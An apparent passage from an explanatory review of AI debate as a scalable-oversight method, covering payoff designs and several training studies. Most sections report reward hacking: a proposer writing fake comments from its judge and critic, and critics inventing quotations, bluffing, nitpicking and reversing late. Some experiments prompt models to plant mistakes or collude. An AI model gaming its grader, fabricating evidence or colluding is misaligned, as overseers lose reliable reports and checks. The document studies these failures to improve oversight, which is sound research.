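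Kosoy also sketched a version with four agents, where two give answers and two debate them. A hidden coin flip makes one answerer the proponent, rewarded for the judge's confidence in its answer, and the other the opponent, penalised for the judge's confidence in the proponent's answer. The opponent has no reason to copy an answer it wants the judge to reject, and the judge can't tell which answer came from which role. Scott Garrabrant's idea, which abramdemski relayed and thought would completely remove the difficulty, was to have the debaters defend answers to unrelated questions, so their answers would almost never match. The judge would decide which side had defended its claim better. After training, the model would know how to defend claims it was given, but getting it to answer a question would take another trick.

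Another remedy was to use multiple-choice questions and assign each debater an option, which abramdemski thought would largely solve the problem. But he noted that the true answer to a complicated question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". Nobody in the thread tested any of these proposals.

A team that trained Qwen3-30B debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 ran into this problem. The researchers did not want to assign positions, but when they let both debaters propose solutions, the two often gave essentially the same one. The debaters then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued over superficial and irrelevant details. The team didn't report how often this happened, but one would expect it given the payoff. For their main experiments, the researchers switched to a proposer-critic format because it produced real disagreements more easily.

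### Assigning opposed answers

The oldest remedy is to give each debater a different answer to defend, as Irving and colleagues did when they made one player lie about a handwritten digit. The answers then always differ, so *d* is 1. It also simplifies the reward. If the judge divides its confidence between two options, *v*<sub>B</sub> = 1 − *v*<sub>A</sub>, and the comparative payoff becomes

*R*<sub>A</sub> = (1 + *v*<sub>A</sub> − (1 − *v*<sub>A</sub>)) / 2 = *v*<sub>A</sub>.

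A trainer can therefore pay each debater for the judge's confidence in its own answer and still reward it for attacking the other.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned answers to human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of verified quotation. The debaters gave opening statements simultaneously, then took turns until the judge ended the debate.

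Each debater's score was log<sub>2</sub> *q*, where *q* is the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. At 50% each, both score −1. If A's rebuttal moves the judge to 80% for A's answer, A's score rises to −0.32 and B's falls to −2.32. The total changes from −2 to −2.64, so the game is not strictly constant-sum, but neither debater can gain unless the other loses. Because the score is logarithmic, a drop from 20% to 10% lowers it by one point, as much as a drop from 100% to 50%, so a losing debater still has good reason to answer an objection that would cause such a drop.

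The judge's score was log<sub>2</sub> of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This rule rewards judges for stating their real beliefs and for stopping once another round seems unlikely to help. Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly to end the debate sooner. The scores determined leaderboard places but did not affect pay.

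Judges were right in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% of consultancies with randomly assigned answers. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. With GPT-4 as the debater, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. The experiments involved no training, so they show how skilled people behaved when the debaters' payoffs were opposed. A model trained with those payoffs might learn to behave differently.

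### Training models on assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model in a similar setting the following year. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they first fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small open model, on debates by people and by GPT-4. They also fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

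To improve the debater, they used a modified form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the better one more likely relative to the worse. Whenever it was the chosen debater's turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. The standard method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, turning two rewards *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

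*P* = σ(7*C*<sub>0</sub> − 7*C*<sub>1</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). Rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 0.80, while rewards of 0.80 and 0.75 give only 0.59. They ran two rounds of this training and added 7,512 pairs of speeches in each.

The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Models trained as consultants also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate. These results were evidence that training debaters against each other could help a judge, though they came from an 8-billion-parameter model and a single kind of reading task.

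The assigned sides gave these debaters a clear reason to rebut each other, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttal affected the verdicts. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, where it read arguments for both sides but neither side had seen the other's. The judge was also just as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttal, as in those with two.

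The debaters did produce what looked like rebuttals. In the published example transcript, both second speeches open by accusing the opponent of misinterpreting a character's words. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether such replies failed to engage with the argument or whether the judge didn't benefit from them. Comparing debate with double consultancy doesn't answer this question, because the consultants were trained differently from the debaters. The clearest change after training was that the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Quotations help a judge who can't read the story, but a debater can add them without answering its opponent.

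### What assigned sides give up

In the 2018 proposal, no agent has to lie, but assigning sides removes that feature. If only one of the two answers is correct, half the speeches defend a false answer, and training reinforces the persuasive ones. Judge accuracy can rise even as the model gets better at defending false answers.

Some researchers consider this a useful test. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 on the post by Elasky and colleagues also argued that research on scalable oversight should study the adversarial setting, and that a format in which the critic is free to agree looked more like grader assistance. A debater told to defend a falsehood can stand in for a future model that tries to deceive its judge. Assigning the correct answer to each side equally often also keeps the judge from relying on how often debaters usually tell the truth. Elasky and colleagues replied that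 they hoped to train models in both settings.

The bigger problem with assigning sides is that it cannot teach a model to choose better answers. When Arnesen and colleagues let their model choose a side after its initial fine-tuning, it picked the correct one 66% of the time, and the debate reward gave it no incentive to choose better. Assigning sides also requires someone to supply the candidate answers. Multiple-choice tests include them, but on an open question both candidates may be wrong, and Elasky and Nakasako found that judges then tend to endorse plausible arguments.

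### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

Experiments with assigned sides can still show which answer a debater would do better to choose. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the judge's probability for the true answer when the agent argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the judge's probability for the false answer when the agent argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29, so the agent earns more by telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

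They introduced the measure because a judge who believes whatever the agent says can still be highly accurate if the agent usually argues for the correct answer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to do more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. But such a judge would believe a lie just as readily, so both probabilities are 1 and the agent score difference is 0.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, switching the agent's side also switches its opponent's, so the judge sees the same transcript either way. Then *p*<sub>false</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>, and the agent score difference provides much the same information as judge accuracy.

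A debater that chooses its own answer faces a different comparison, because its opponent doesn't switch sides in response. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 0.8 whenever the two answers differ, and each debater scores 0.5 for a tie. Against a truthful opponent, telling the truth scores 0.5 and lying scores 0.2. Against an opponent that tells the same lie, telling the truth scores 0.8 and lying scores 0.5. The advantage of truth is 0.3 in both cases, half the 0.6 gap between assigned sides. So ties can remove the reward for rebuttal while leaving a reward for answering correctly, provided the judge favours the truth when the answers differ.

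Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as agents. They replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score, on which the largest possible difference is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. Neither extra turns nor letting debaters speak in sequence made a significant difference, so there is again little evidence that rebuttal helped. The experiment also used models prompted to imitate honest and dishonest agents, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might argue differently.

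Assigning debaters positions on an answer, instead of assigning the answers themselves, also keeps them opposed. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training copies of a model to argue yes or no on any answer, and to argue for alternative answers. Yes-or-no positions create a proposer-critic debate, in which the critic must always disagree. The two never tie, and training can still improve the proposed answer. But when the proposer gives the correct answer, 47, the critic has to attack it.

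## Paying a critic when the answer is rejected

In their August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for getting the proposer's answer rejected, so it always had an incentive to look for mistakes.

### One verdict, two opposed rewards

The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. Suppose the proposer answers 53 in the counting problem. If the critic writes something useless and the judge casts four votes for 53, each player receives 0.5. If the critic instead points out that the solution counted 15 twice, and only one vote still goes to 53, *r* falls to 0.125 and the critic's reward rises to 0.875. The critic gains the full reduction in *r*, whereas the comparative payoff would give it half of that reduction and separate verdicts in a two-solution debate would give it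 nothing for the remark.

The judge still rules only on the final answer and is not instructed to give separate credit for a good critique. As with the comparative payoff, each debater has an incentive to attack because it is rewarded when the judge rejects the other's answer.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar payoff for two debaters who defend different answers. If a human judge is 75% confident in answer A, its defender gets a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one. The speaker relies on evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run, to keep the debaters from making things up. In a debate about mathematics, the main evidence is the proposer's working, which the judge can check line by line.

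The payoff affects the proposer through the difference between what right and wrong answers earn:

Δ = *r*<sub>right</sub> − *r*<sub>wrong</sub>.

Suppose that without a critic, a judge gives the right answer, 47, seven votes out of eight and the wrong answer, 53, four. Then Δ is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. Now add a critic whose good objection to 53 reduces it to one vote, and whose weak objection to 47 reduces it to six. Δ rises to 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The critic strengthens the proposer's incentive to be right as long as it takes more votes from wrong answers than from right ones. An unfair critic can meet that condition, which is why Kenton and colleagues, in their blog post, can tolerate a critic that lies.

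Averaged over many solutions, Δ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This is Youden's J, the measure that the Palaestra group used to check its comparisons. A judge whose J is zero gives the proposer no reason, on average, to prefer right answers, however generous or strict it is. (Training compares attempts at the same problem, so the average can hide problems on which the judge rewards the wrong answer.)

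### Accuracy with and without the critic

Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model they trained, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. They wanted this arrangement because it resembles a future in which an older model supervises the training of its more capable successor.

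Kenton and colleagues also wanted their model to have room to improve, and it did, as both proposer and critic. The team that trained Qwen3-30B debaters used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve from the start. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why that team restricted how long its model could reason.

They trained with RLVR once, with RLAIF three times using different random seeds, and with debate four times. Three of the debate runs differed in the critic's word limit, and the fourth used a different prompt for the critic. They pooled the runs of each method after checking that the debate runs behaved alike.

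| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR, answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points above that of RLAIF, and RLVR's was 4.7 points above it. The share of the performance gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

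The percentage makes the gain sound larger than it is. Out of 1,000 new problems, the debate-trained model would solve about 21 more than the RLAIF model. The percentage is also imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. A rough calculation from the interval bounds puts debate's advantage between 0.7 and 3.5 points, and the share of the gap recovered between about a sixth and three quarters.

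Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than RLAIF's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. They treated the several solutions sampled for each problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty. The RLVR figure also comes from a single run.

In another respect, comparing peaks favors RLAIF. The experimenters took each run's peak to be the point in training where the model did best on validation problems with known answers. A trainer who needs a model judge usually has no such answers and so would not know when to stop. After the peak, accuracy fell under RLAIF but stayed near its highest value under debate, so training for too long would lose much more accuracy with RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its two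 extra points at the peak, and that stability is the better argument for adding a critic.

### What the proposer learned when nobody opposed it

The judge's verdicts also became less reliable during the decline under RLAIF. Its weights stayed fixed, but the solutions it read changed. Kenton and colleagues tracked its reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth.

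The coefficient can fall while the rewards rise, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 solutions, 700 have the right answer. At first, the judge accepts 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Then the proposer learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.93, but the coefficient drops to 0.33. The extra reward for being right, Δ, shrinks from 0.60 to 0.19, so the proposer has less reason to improve its mathematics and relatively more reason to improve its presentation.

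The RLAIF runs followed this pattern. Reward kept climbing, the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy rose at first and then declined. In the debate runs, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that this may explain debate's higher peak accuracy, since the model could keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion took over.

The unopposed proposer adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Its most common trick was to write fake comments from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

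One of the published solutions deals with an office puzzle. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was always still to be typed and came first, so it counted only the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 left in the pile and answered 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent. Adding up these possibilities for every set of remaining letters gives 704.

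After its argument, the proposer wrote that the critic, Bob, could find no flaws and that the judge found the reasoning easy to follow. It then wrote several times that it was going to be rewarded. The judge restated the argument, called it sound and accepted 128 as the answer. The judge's replies also got worse during RLAIF training. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of testing them.

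Kenton and colleagues' published solution prompt warns the proposer that an opponent called Bob will check its work for any possible error. The RLAIF model appears to have received this warning too, since it wrote lines for Bob. If so, the threat of criticism did not keep the model honest, and it learned to write Bob's part in its own favour.

Tricks of this kind also spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model hacked the judge sooner. The cut hurt RLVR more than RLAIF, with RLVR's rewards on training problems carrying over less well to new ones. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If they are right, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit that it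 then uses everywhere.

Late in the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it no longer impersonated anyone. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step. A critic rewarded when the answer is rejected has an obvious reason to tell the judge that an endorsement is fake. However, the researchers say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or how.

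Making solutions easier to check had no such effect. In a separate test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. They suspect the format used capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

### Slower training

Debate needed more training steps to reach peak performance. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Because both roles used the same weights, improving one could also interfere with the other. Giving each role its own weights would avoid this but double the memory.

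Some of debate's apparent resistance to hacking could come from its lower learning rate, because a model that changes more slowly also takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues don't report an RLAIF run at the reduced rate, which would have separated the effect of the learning rate from that of debate. The absence of impersonation late in training and the long plateau in accuracy suggest, but don't prove, that the critic did more than delay hacking.

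The researchers also couldn't tell from the rewards alone whether the two players had stopped learning, because a proposer and critic that improve at the same speed keep winning at the same rate. To find out, they paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Against the same critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training, roughly when validation accuracy levelled off. Critics improved for about the first 25%. After those points, neither player consistently did better than its predecessor against the same opponents.

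The pairings showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. The test covered only neighbouring stages of training, from 5% earlier to 5% later, so it could have missed a longer cycle.

### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The standard judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it may not have needed much help. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. A judge this limited can hardly solve a competition problem itself, so it has to rely on what the debaters write.

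They then compared three formats. In the first, the judge saw only a solution, and in the second it also saw a critique. In the third, the proposer also rebutted the critique before the judge voted. The rebuttal received the same *r* as the original solution, so the proposer had as much reason to defeat an objection as the critic had to raise one.

The weakened judge's correlation with the truth held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with only a solution. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained the model to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level.

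In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal gave no benefit, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found when they removed rebuttals from debates between untrained models. The result with the weakened judge suggests that rebuttals help when training pressure would otherwise overwhelm the judge.

The rebuttals were less reassuring. The proposer used bold type and capitals and accused the critic of bad faith. In one published debate, the task was to write *x* + *y* as a fraction in lowest terms, given *y* = ¾*x* and *x*<sup>*y*</sup> = *y*<sup>*x*</sup>, and then add its numerator and denominator. The proposer correctly found 448/81, and so 529. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted 529 in a few sentences. But the answer followed from algebra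 that the critic had not questioned, and the derivative only helped to explain why *x* and *y* could differ, so the exchange removed a distraction that the critic had introduced.

Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but admit that the later turns lacked the arguments they had hoped for. The longer format also trains the solution less often, because the trainer picks one of three turns at random instead of one of two. Like the lower learning rate, this might slow the hacking regardless of the rebuttal's content.

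### Telling the players to mislead the judge

In another test, the researchers prompted the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, plant a subtle mistake that changed the answer, and present the result as a genuine attempt. The reward scheme stayed the same, so the proposer still received a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer.

At first the model obeyed the instruction to be wrong, though often clumsily. In one case it had to find the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are different. Its method found no solution, and it then gave 1024 without explanation. The right answer is 4096, since the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. Some of the model's solutions even mentioned the instruction.

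As training continued, the model began to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. With both debate and RLAIF, accuracy started much lower than usual but peaked near its usual level, presumably because right answers got more votes and so attempts that disobeyed the prompt received more reward. The critic was not necessary for this recovery, but it helped afterwards, since debate again kept the judge more reliable and reached a higher peak accuracy than RLAIF.

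The weakened judge made a harsher test possible, in which the critic also received a misleading prompt, to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Together, the two prompts called for collusion, in which the proposer would give a false answer and the critic would vouch for it. The payoff discouraged this, because a critic that vouched for a false answer gave up the reward for getting it rejected. Peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates with ordinary prompts.

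The same reward did nothing to discourage the other half of the critic's instructions, which was to invent objections to right answers. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge believed an invented objection, and it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge often believed them, so its verdicts were less accurate than usual even though the proposer's answers were no less accurate than usual.

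Kenton and colleagues describe the test as fairly mild. A model can easily unlearn an instruction in a prompt when ignoring it is rewarded, but a model that had acquired a deceptive aim during earlier training might not give it up so readily. In their blog post, they add that even in theory, debate works only if both players try to win. They expect that sufficiently misaligned models could collude from the start. They hope to begin training before models reach that point, and to ensure that any small move towards collusion would bring no benefit.

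### When a flawed step leaves the answer open

Judging only the final answer has a different drawback here than in the June post about two-solution debate. The critic has a strong incentive to find a flaw in the proposer's reasoning, but the flaw may not prove that the answer is wrong.

Suppose a proposer is counting the numbers up to 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5. It says there are 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 shared ones, and gets 47. Both counts are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the answer is right. The critic points out that there are only 33 multiples of 3. A judge that fixes that error and trusts the rest will calculate 33 + 19 − 6 = 46 and reject the right answer. To avoid this, the judge has to check the multiples of 5 and the overlap as well, which amounts to solving the problem itself.

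Kenton and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their design. Once a critic has exposed a flaw, the judge can no longer trust the proposer's result and may have to derive the correct answer itself to check whether they match. This is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong. Even if the debate leads the judge to a single claim that it can settle, as the 2018 proposal intended, the judge may still not know how to vote.

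A transcript from late in one debate run shows a judge in this position. For positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, let

*E* = *x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x*  and  *F* = *y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*.

The problem is to find the smallest possible value of *EF* when *E* + *F* = 8. The proposer found a lower bound for *E* of about 3.62, assumed that *E* could equal it, and obtained a minimum of about 15.86. The critic replied in a few sentences that no positive numbers give that value of *E*. The judge confirmed the objection, then spent most of its very long reply looking for the true minimum. It tried standard inequalities, several special cases and the discriminant of a cubic equation. It also considered the case where two of the ratios are equal, which leads to the right answer of 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, but it did not finish the calculation. In the end, it rejected the proposer's answer because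 one of the steps behind it was wrong.

That verdict was correct, and in this case the objection nearly justified it. If neither *E* nor *F* can equal 3.62, the product never equals 15.86, so 15.86 cannot be the minimum. But the judge relied on the rule that a flawed step makes the answer wrong, and by that rule it would also have rejected 47 in the example above.

This rule may work fairly well on competition problems. Suppose that 75% of the answers are right, and that every wrong solution has a flawed step but only 10% of right solutions do. Once the judge has confirmed a flaw, the chance that the answer is right drops from 75% to 23%. Rejecting the answer is then usually correct, so the critic usually earns its reward for a valid criticism. Rejection is less reliable on tasks where right answers often come with flawed arguments.

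A trainer could instead ask the judge to assess the whole argument and reject it if the critic confirms a single flaw. The judge would then reject many right answers over harmless slips, and the critic would have more trivial faults to choose from. An answer key could no longer show how often the judge was right, since it doesn't cover the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues already partly do this. They instruct their judge to rule against any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the proposer might cite theorems that do not exist. A critic can therefore win by pointing out a missing proof even when the final answer is correct.

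The results come only from mathematics, where an experimenter can check the final answer. Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or merely plausible arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones where correctness is ambiguous or depends on values. They want to try debate on such tasks next. Because there would be no answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and having a more capable judge, not used in training, estimate whether the answers had improved.

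## What a critic learns when only rejection pays

A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* gains nothing by admitting that an answer is right. Suppose the proposer correctly answers 47 in the counting problem, and seven of the judge's eight votes would go to that answer without any help. If the critic confirms the answer, the eighth vote probably goes to 47 too, and the critic earns 0. If it writes something vague, the votes stay as they were and it earns 0.125. If it claims that the proposer missed some multiples of 3, and the proposer loses two votes as a result, it earns 0.375. Bluffing also doesn't hurt the critic in later debates. The judge's weights stay fixed and it reads each debate separately, so it can't take into account how often this critic invents objections.

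This reward doesn't depend on whether an attack engages with the proposer's argument. A critic that calls the whole solution inadequate, without mentioning any particular claim, gets the same reward as one that finds a real mistake, as long as the proposer loses the same number of votes.

The reward for honest criticism is also limited. If the judge rejects only wrong answers, the critic's average reward cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Against a proposer that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.20, and it falls as the proposer improves. The critic can exceed this limit only by getting correct answers rejected.

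### Harsh critiques and late reversals

The 2026 study that trained Qwen3-30B debaters gives the clearest example of a critic doing this. One model played both proposer and critic on the harder problems (levels 4 and 5) from MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. In the two-turn version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and another response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. The judge assessed whether the solution was valid. In one set of runs, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and in the other it was another copy of the debaters' model.

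The researchers compared debate with two training methods that had no critic. They expected RLVR to perform best and consultancy, in which the judge read only the proposer's solution, to perform worst. In consultancy, a weak judge's errors would make the reward less accurate, and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge's biases, perhaps with tricks resembling jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).

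With the Llama judge, the results matched these expectations. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose under all four methods, and both versions of debate ranked between consultancy and RLVR. Accuracy also rose with the stronger judge, but the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

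Over the same period, the judge became less accurate. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

The researchers found in the transcripts that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or did not amount to a proof. They call these spurious critiques. The problems require only a final answer, so the critic could complain about a missing proof in almost any correct solution without understanding the mathematics.

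In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to write at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn. The researchers call this a back-stab. The judge votes only after the last turn, so the early agreement doesn't hurt the critic. It also wastes the proposer's reply, because there is no objection to answer yet.

The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic always gains from a rejection and has no separate incentive to be honest, and it has a last-mover advantage because nobody can answer its final statement. They expect other models and tasks to produce similar behaviour under the same rules.

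### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

The following invented figures show how much worse the verdicts can get before a proposer that is right 80% of the time loses its incentive to be right.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that match the truth | Extra reward for a right answer | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
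| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dominant | 2% | 1% | 21% | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Against the harsh critic, most of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but the proposer still gets substantially more reward for right answers. Against the dominant critic, that extra reward has almost vanished, and noise in the verdicts would probably hide it. The Qwen3-30B runs resembled the second row, since accuracy continued to rise while the judge rejected more correct solutions. They don't show how much more the critic could sway the judge before the proposer stopped learning.

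The researchers present these results as early signs of promise and don't claim that either method is better. The published curves come from a single random seed, although other experiments they ran were consistent with them. They hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They did not test which parts of the setup mattered, and in particular did not try keeping the critic fixed while the proposer learns. The debaters' prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, whose effect they did not measure.

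They may have added noise to the critic's training by comparing each critique's reward with the average for eight debates on the same problem, each with its own solution. Kenton and colleagues instead compared critiques of a single solution.

These caveats weaken the comparison with consultancy more than they weaken the evidence about the critic. Spurious critiques appeared with both judges, as one would expect when the critic is rewarded only for rejection.

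### Nitpicking and bluffing in the DeepMind runs

The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Their training method can produce this change even if the critic never wins a majority of the judge's votes. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of one correct solution. Five confirm the answer and receive a reward of 0. The other three each raise a quibble that wins one of the judge's eight votes, and receive 0.125. The average reward is about 0.05, so training makes the quibbles more likely and the confirmations less likely, even though the judge accepts the solution every time.

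Training produced the same adversarial critic with either of two prompts, even though the default prompt called for the opposite behavior. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, told it to confirm correct solutions, and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The alternative prompt told it never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if it found no mistake, to direct the judge to the part that most deserved attention.

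This critic mainly used two tactics. One was to point out steps that the proposer had actually skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. This is the engagement that the designers of debate hope for. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers could be complex. Such quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

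A published debate from 60% of the way through training shows a bluff that failed. The problem asks for every *x* that makes

log<sub>2</sub> *x*,  1 + log<sub>4</sub> *x*,  log<sub>8</sub> 4*x*

consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly found 64 and 1/4. It also checked separately whether the first term could be zero, which would require *x* = 1, and ruled this out because the terms would be 0, 1 and 2/3. The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error" and accused the proposer of contradicting itself in that check. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer.

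The critic's phrase comes from the prompt, where it describes mistakes that prove an answer wrong. After training, the critic applied the phrase to a correct solution. It also did not mention the one point a reader might reasonably question. For *x* = 1/4 the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence do not allow a ratio of zero.

The critic behaved worse in front of the weakened judge. In debates without a rebuttal, it mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying errors, and the judge was easily swayed.

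A judge could expose an invented quotation by rereading the solution, but this one apparently did not. A program could do it more reliably by searching the solution for the quoted words. The human debates about science-fiction stories used verified quotations, but Kenton and colleagues don't describe such a check.

The judge's instructions said to ignore persuasive language and examine the critique carefully, because the critic was supposed to look for flaws even in correct solutions. The standard judge usually followed these instructions, but the weakened one did not. In experiments without training, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. This matters even more after training with 1 − *r*, because when a critic calls every solution wrong, its verdict gives the judge no information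 and only its reasons can help.

### Whether the critic's honesty matters

Kenton and colleagues accept a lying critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer. They even see some benefit in the critic's advantage, since the proposer has to write a solution convincing enough to withstand whatever attack the critic chooses. The Qwen3-30B researchers consider a similar view, that dishonest later turns may be acceptable if only the quality of the proposals matters. Their accuracy results support this view, as does the DeepMind test in which a critic told to mislead the judge did little harm to the proposer's accuracy.

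One objection is that the critic and the proposer are the same model, so even if the trainer throws away the critiques, the deployed model still has the weights trained to write them. In discussing reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues argue that if training often rewards a coding agent for getting around what its user wanted, the agent may come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means. The same reasoning seems to apply to a critic that gets more reward for inventing quotations after being told to be truthful.

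A prompt that openly asks for the strongest case against the solution might reduce this risk, because an aggressive critic would then be following its instructions. Giving the critic separate weights would keep it out of the deployed model. Neither team measured whether the critic's habits affected the model's honesty elsewhere, and both leave work on honesty or deception for later.

Another objection is that the verdict itself may matter after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate on a deployed model's output to catch undesirable behaviour. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable and that the judge behaves as it does with the harsh critic in the table. It would flag 190 of the 200 bad outputs but also 560 of the good ones, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

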